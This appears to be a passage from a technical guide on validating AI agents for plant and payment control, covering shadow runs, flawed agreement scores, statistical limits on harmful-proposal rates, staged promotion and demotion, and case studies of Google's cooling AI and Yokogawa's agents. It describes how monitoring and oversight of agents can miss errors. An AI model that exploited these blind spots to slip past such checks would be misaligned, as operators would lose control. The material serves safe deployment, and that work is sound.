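In shadow mode, unlike in a digital twin, the agent works from the real plant's readings or a company's real invoices. Its proposals are not executed, and the operators keep running the process as before.

### How a shadow run works

Suppose an agent is being considered for control of a heated vessel. Every five minutes, the following happens:

1. The plant server sends the agent the current readings over a read-only connection.
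2. The agent proposes an action, which may be to change nothing.
3. The policy engine judges the proposal as it would a live command.
4. The recorder stores the readings, the proposal, the verdict and the time the agent took.
5. The operators, who don't see the proposal, run the vessel. The recorder adds what they did and how the vessel responded.

*The Integrator Advantage* (2026) sets out a 90-day plan for a company's first agent and calls shadow mode the plan's most important discipline. It says a shadow run should expose missing data, fragile connections, needless escalations and corrections that employees make without telling anyone. For example, a clerk may know that one supplier always misquotes its order numbers and fix them from memory. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds that a shadow run measures how often real inputs differ from test inputs, and that the run's records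 make realistic test cases for later versions.

Engineers must tell the agent that its last proposal was not carried out, or it may conclude that the heater is broken and ask for more heat, which can distort the results. The policy engine's running totals can also distort them. In shadow mode there are no past changes to add up, so engineers must decide whether to count proposals as if they had taken effect.

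Comparing the proposals with the operators' actions and the engine's verdicts gives four kinds of result:

| | Engine allows the proposal | Engine refuses the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and operator choose the same action | Routine agreement | The rule may be too strict, or the operator may have broken it |
| They choose different actions | Either may be right, so an engineer should look | The rule may have stopped a mistake or a useful change |

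### What a shadow run cannot observe

The plant responds only to the operator. If the operator keeps the setpoint at 72 °C and the agent proposes 77 °C, the record shows how the vessel behaved at 72 °C, but not whether 77 °C would have improved the product or set off an alarm.

A shadow run also tests the agent only one step at a time. Five minutes after each decision, the agent receives a state that the operator produced, so its mistakes never build on each other. In Rosenthal's distillation tests, the language model's targets drifted in a series of small steps. In a shadow run, operators who kept bringing the column back to specification could have hidden that drift completely.

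This problem is smaller for payments. If a clerk rejects a false invoice that the agent would have paid, the agent's mistake is obvious even though no money moved. A trading agent's shadow orders don't affect prices, so, like market replay, they can't show how the market would have reacted to real orders.

Engineers can partly fill the gap by replaying disagreements in the digital twin. They start the twin from the recorded state and run the operator's action, whose real outcome they know. Suppose the twin predicts a peak of 74.5 °C and the vessel reached 75.3 °C, so the prediction was 0.8 °C too low. They then run the agent's action from the same state. If the twin predicts 77.9 °C, adding 0.8 °C gives a corrected estimate of 78.7 °C, which is below an 80 °C limit.

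The correction assumes that the twin makes the same error for both actions, which is doubtful if it learned from operators who rarely varied what they did. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in two large buildings. The existing controller followed fixed rules, so many of its actions never varied in the historical data. Neural networks trained on that data often ignored the actions and predicted energy use from the plant's state alone, yet their predictions still looked accurate on the old data.

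The team found the fault by changing one input at a time. For example, they moved a chiller's temperature setpoint by 0.5 °F and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change engineers expected. A twin should pass a similar test before anyone relies on its replays.

### Why agreement is a poor score

The easiest way to score a shadow run is to count how often the agent and the operator agree. *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* (2025) labels every disagreement "Human-Required" and calculates

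α = (tasks − disagreements) ÷ tasks

A person decides without seeing the AI's answer, which keeps the comparison fair, but the score, α, counts every disagreement against the AI, even when the person is wrong. If α falls below a target, the developers must rework the system.

A high agreement score may be easy to get. If operators change a setpoint about once an hour and the agent decides every five minutes, operators make no change at about 264 of the day's 288 decision points. A program that always proposed "no change" would agree with them about 92% of the time.

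The score also penalizes an agent for doing better than the operators. Google's cooling controller learned to produce colder water than usual in winter, which saved energy and surprised the data-centre staff. A shadow run would have counted each of those decisions as a failure and given a score of 100% to an agent that copied the operators' wasteful habits.

A fairer method is to have engineers judge each disagreement without knowing which action was the agent's, then count harmful proposals separately from harmless or better ones. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) describes a draft standard for recording work shared by people and agents. An optional field records whether a person who changed an agent's output refined the same decision or substituted another. Many refinements suggest that the agent decides well but carries out its decisions badly,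 while many substitutions suggest poor judgement. Shahid and colleagues also warn against assuming that human corrections are right, because reviewers can be inconsistent, biased or rushed.

### What 3,000 clean decisions prove

Suppose reviewers find no harmful proposal in 3,000 independent decisions. The rule used for the payment contest gives a 95% upper bound of

3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

At one decision every five minutes, 3,000 decisions take about ten days. An agent with a true harmful-proposal rate of 0.1% would make one harmful proposal every three or four days on average.

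Making decisions more often does not help, because the agent would also have more chances to do harm. What matters is how long the run lasts:

| Length of a run with no harmful proposals | Decisions | Rate that the run cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | About 3,000 | One every 3 or 4 days |
| 90 days | About 26,000 | One a month |
| 1 year | About 105,000 | One every 4 months |
| 3 years | About 315,000 | One a year |

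The earlier layer-of-protection calculation assumed one harmful command a year. A ten-day run with no harmful commands is compatible with a rate of about 105 a year. Few companies would wait the three years needed to show that the rate is as low as assumed, so the case for letting an agent act has to rest mainly on its operating limits and on independent protection.

The bound is weaker if the decisions are not independent. If the vessel takes three hours to change much, 36 consecutive decisions concern almost the same situation, and 3,000 decisions amount to about 83 independent ones. The upper bound on the share of harmful decisions rises to 3 ÷ 83, or 3.6%. Errors would also cluster, since an agent that misjudges a situation may repeat the mistake until the situation changes.

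Some conditions last much longer than three hours. If a plant gets a new batch of raw material each week, a two-week run covers only two batches. If the agent handles both correctly and the trials are independent, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate per batch is 1 − √0.05, or about 78%.

Rare faults may not occur during a run. A cooling valve that sticks once in 20 years has about a 0.14% chance of sticking during a ten-day run. An agent that always responded to a stuck valve by adding heat would almost certainly finish that run without making the error.

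The bound also assumes that reviewers recognize every harmful proposal. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 0.2%. The agent must also stay the same throughout the shadow run, so if engineers rewrite its instructions on day six, the count has to start again. *READY or Not* (2026) likewise freezes its rules for human oversight after selecting them on one set of cases, then tests the whole system on cases it has held back.

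### From advice to autonomy

After shadow mode, a company can increase the agent's authority in steps. *AI-GRACE* (2026) distinguishes five levels: assisting, recommending, acting with approval, acting alone within an approved mandate, and coordinating broader work under supervision. For the heated vessel, the steps could be:

| Step | What the agent may do | What people do | What the company can learn |
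|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Record proposals | Run the vessel without seeing them | How the agent responds to real inputs |
| Advice | Show proposals to operators | Decide and make any change | Whether operators find the advice useful |
| Approved actions | Send a command after approval | Approve each command | What the agent's own commands do |
| Narrow autonomy | Move one setpoint by up to 3 °C | Watch, and review a sample | What a series of its commands does |
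| Wider limits | Use a larger range or more setpoints | Handle exceptions and review a sample | How its actions work in combination |

The shadow comparison should finish before the advice stage begins. Once operators can see the agent's proposals, some will follow them, and agreement will rise even if the agent has not improved.

An agent doesn't have to reach full autonomy. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes an agent that could find and repair gaps in data from start to finish. Its owners still require a supervisor to approve important actions, because starting a repair job without oversight carries a significant operational risk. *The Integrator Advantage* goes further and lists autonomous payment and safety control among the uses that small and medium-sized companies should avoid.

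*AI-GRACE* also requires the decision to cover simultaneous actions and total exposure, such as the combined spending of several payment agents.

### Promotion and automatic demotion

CHAP has two modes after shadow mode. In trial mode, the agent's output can take effect but people review all of it. In production mode, the company's policy decides what people review. The sample rule for promotion requires all of the following:

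- The agent has completed a minimum number of tasks.
- There have been no critical incidents or policy violations.
- People have overridden or rejected no more than a set share of its output.
- The agent has declined to decide about as often as expected.
- People in the required roles have signed off.

The condition on declining is meant to catch both an agent that refuses so many tasks, say half, that it is of little use and one that never refuses and may be guessing. Shahid and colleagues also recommend checking that performance holds up across shifts, teams and data conditions.

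Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, promote an agent separately for each skill, so it could control a temperature on its own while still needing approval to start a pump. They divide its work into equal batches and measure the correction rate, which is the share of outputs that a person had to correct. To be promoted, the agent needs a correction rate that is below a fixed ceiling and lower than it was three batches earlier. If the company has a validated quality score, enough outputs must pass that too. A person must then authorize the promotion.

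Under the requirement to improve, an agent that never needed a correction could not pass, because its number of corrections could not fall below zero. The requirement would also let an agent whose quality never changed pass nearly half the time by luck. For a plant, a low limit on corrections over a large number of decisions makes more sense.

The Digital Apprentice demotes a skill without a human decision when the correction rate passes a threshold or the inputs become too unfamiliar. To regain its authority, the agent must meet the promotion conditions again and get a new authorization. This asymmetry suits a plant, where withdrawing write access from a good agent usually does less harm than leaving it with a bad one, provided the fallback works.

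A low correction rate can also mean that reviewers have stopped paying attention. Weber and Taneja recommend planting known errors to check for this. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, a measured correction rate of 3% suggests a true rate of about 5%. The gateway must mark the planted proposals so that it can never execute them. The correction rate also falls once an agent works alone, simply because people check less of its output, so someone should keep reviewing a random sample.

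None of these thresholds has an empirical basis. CHAP deliberately leaves them to each user. Its sample code sends output to full review when the agent's confidence is below 0.70 and to a spot check when it is below 0.85, but these numbers are only examples. The Digital Apprentice's pilot used 40 to 60 text prompts in each group, had a language model score the answers and reported no significance tests. It measured text quality and did not test whether the promotion rule keeps unsafe agents from advancing.

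A plant can instead use its layer-of-protection analysis to find the highest tolerable rate of harmful commands. If no practical trial could show that the agent stays within that rate, the plant can narrow the agent's limits until a mistake within them would be tolerable.

### Retesting after a change

A new model version may behave differently even if it scores better on average. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) allows four outcomes for each new component of a robot's software: activation, activation with conditions, human review or rejection. To be fully activated, a component must be compatible with the rest of the system and diverge little enough in shadow mode. The divergence test has the same weakness as an agreement rate, because it also counts improvements as divergences.

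The plant also changes over time. In the buildings that Luo and colleagues studied, chillers slowly lost efficiency as dirt and minerals built up, then recovered at once after cleaning. Recalibrating the temperature sensors made the readings jump. The software that turned the agent's actions into equipment commands also changed several times during the experiment.

How far back to send an agent after each kind of change is a matter of judgement. A cautious plan would be:

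| Change | Where to restart |
|---|---|
| New model version or new instructions | The twin, then shadow mode |
| New setpoint on the allowlist | The twin, then shadow mode, for that setpoint |
| Recalibrated sensor or cleaned equipment | Approved actions, after checking the twin against new data |
| Looser limit | Scripted tests of the policy engine, then approved actions in the new part of the range |

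The current version can keep running the plant while its replacement runs in shadow mode, but this doesn't suit a controller that keeps learning. Luo and colleagues retrained theirs every day, so strictly, each day's controller was a new version. Such a system depends even more on limits that retraining cannot change.

### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's AI for data-centre cooling went from giving advice to controlling the cooling in about two years. In 2016, it recommended settings to staff, who decided whether to use them. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced a 40% cut in the cooling bill. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that by August 2018 the system was controlling the cooling at several data centres by itself.

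Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that operators had asked for autonomous control because carrying out the system's recommendations took too much effort. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards actions whose predicted effects are too uncertain, then selects the most efficient of the remaining actions that meet its safety limits.

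The cloud system checks each command against limits the operators have written, and the data centre's local control system then applies its own limits before acting. An error in the cloud software therefore can't remove the local limits. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also switch to the conventional rules at any time, and the software makes the handover gradual.

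Google deliberately gave the AI a narrower operating range than it could have used and accepted smaller savings. The improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao measured it against past performance, so weather or equipment changes could account for part of it. They don't report how many commands were refused or how often the system switched to the backup, which would be more useful than the savings for judging safety.

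Luo and colleagues, a team that included DeepMind and Google staff, later tested a similar method more rigorously at two sites. One was a university's cooling plant, and the other served a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The AI and the conventional controller alternated days for three months. The team left out the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. Under the AI, cooling used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

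Those savings are much smaller than Google's figures, but the evidence for them is better. The conventional controller was also a strong baseline, because engineers had tuned it before the trial. However, both tests took place between seasons, and the savings shrank when the weather was hot and demand was high, so a summer trial might have shown smaller savings. The consultancy Uptime Institute similarly warns in *AI cooling optimization* (2026) that published savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site would save.

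The trial also showed how hard it is to write down a safe range. The team and the building managers set 59 limits on the AI's actions and 24 on the resulting conditions, such as temperatures. The AI could always obey the limits on its actions unless they combined to leave no permitted action. It could only predict whether it would meet the limits on conditions, and it sometimes broke them, about as often as the conventional controller did. Some of those limits were too tight for either controller to meet. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the AI returns control to the conventional rules when no action is safe.

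### Yokogawa's agents at Fadhili

The Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia uses reinforcement-learning agents to control its acid gas removal unit, which takes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) built a simulator of the plant and trained and tested the agents in it. The tests included a wide range of disturbances, according to Engineer Live's *AI agency*. Yokogawa then introduced the agents one part of the unit at a time until they controlled the core process, and left the plant's existing interlocks in place.

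The company reported using 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, with far fewer manual interventions. It called these results initial, said a detailed evaluation was still under way, and did not give the baseline period or conditions. Neither account mentions a shadow run or gives the criteria for moving from one part of the unit to the next. Fadhili is therefore good evidence that the operator of a large plant will give such agents direct control, but it tells us much less about how often they make mistakes.

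Yokogawa had used the same algorithm at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), from Le Fil IA, a news site written by AI agents, reports that the algorithm controlled two valves on a distillation column for 35 days in early 2022 and that the owner adopted it permanently in 2023. The column needed 40% less steam than under manual control. By the arithmetic above, even 35 days without a harmful action would be consistent with a rate of about one every 12 days.

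On November 19, 2026, Yokogawa began selling a version of its CENTUM control system with AI functions as standard (Yokogawa, 2026). According to Le Fil IA, the AI runs inside the controller that operates the valves, and operators monitor it on their usual screens like any other control loop. A gateway higher up the network would never receive the AI's commands, so a plant that uses this function needs its operating limits in the controller itself.
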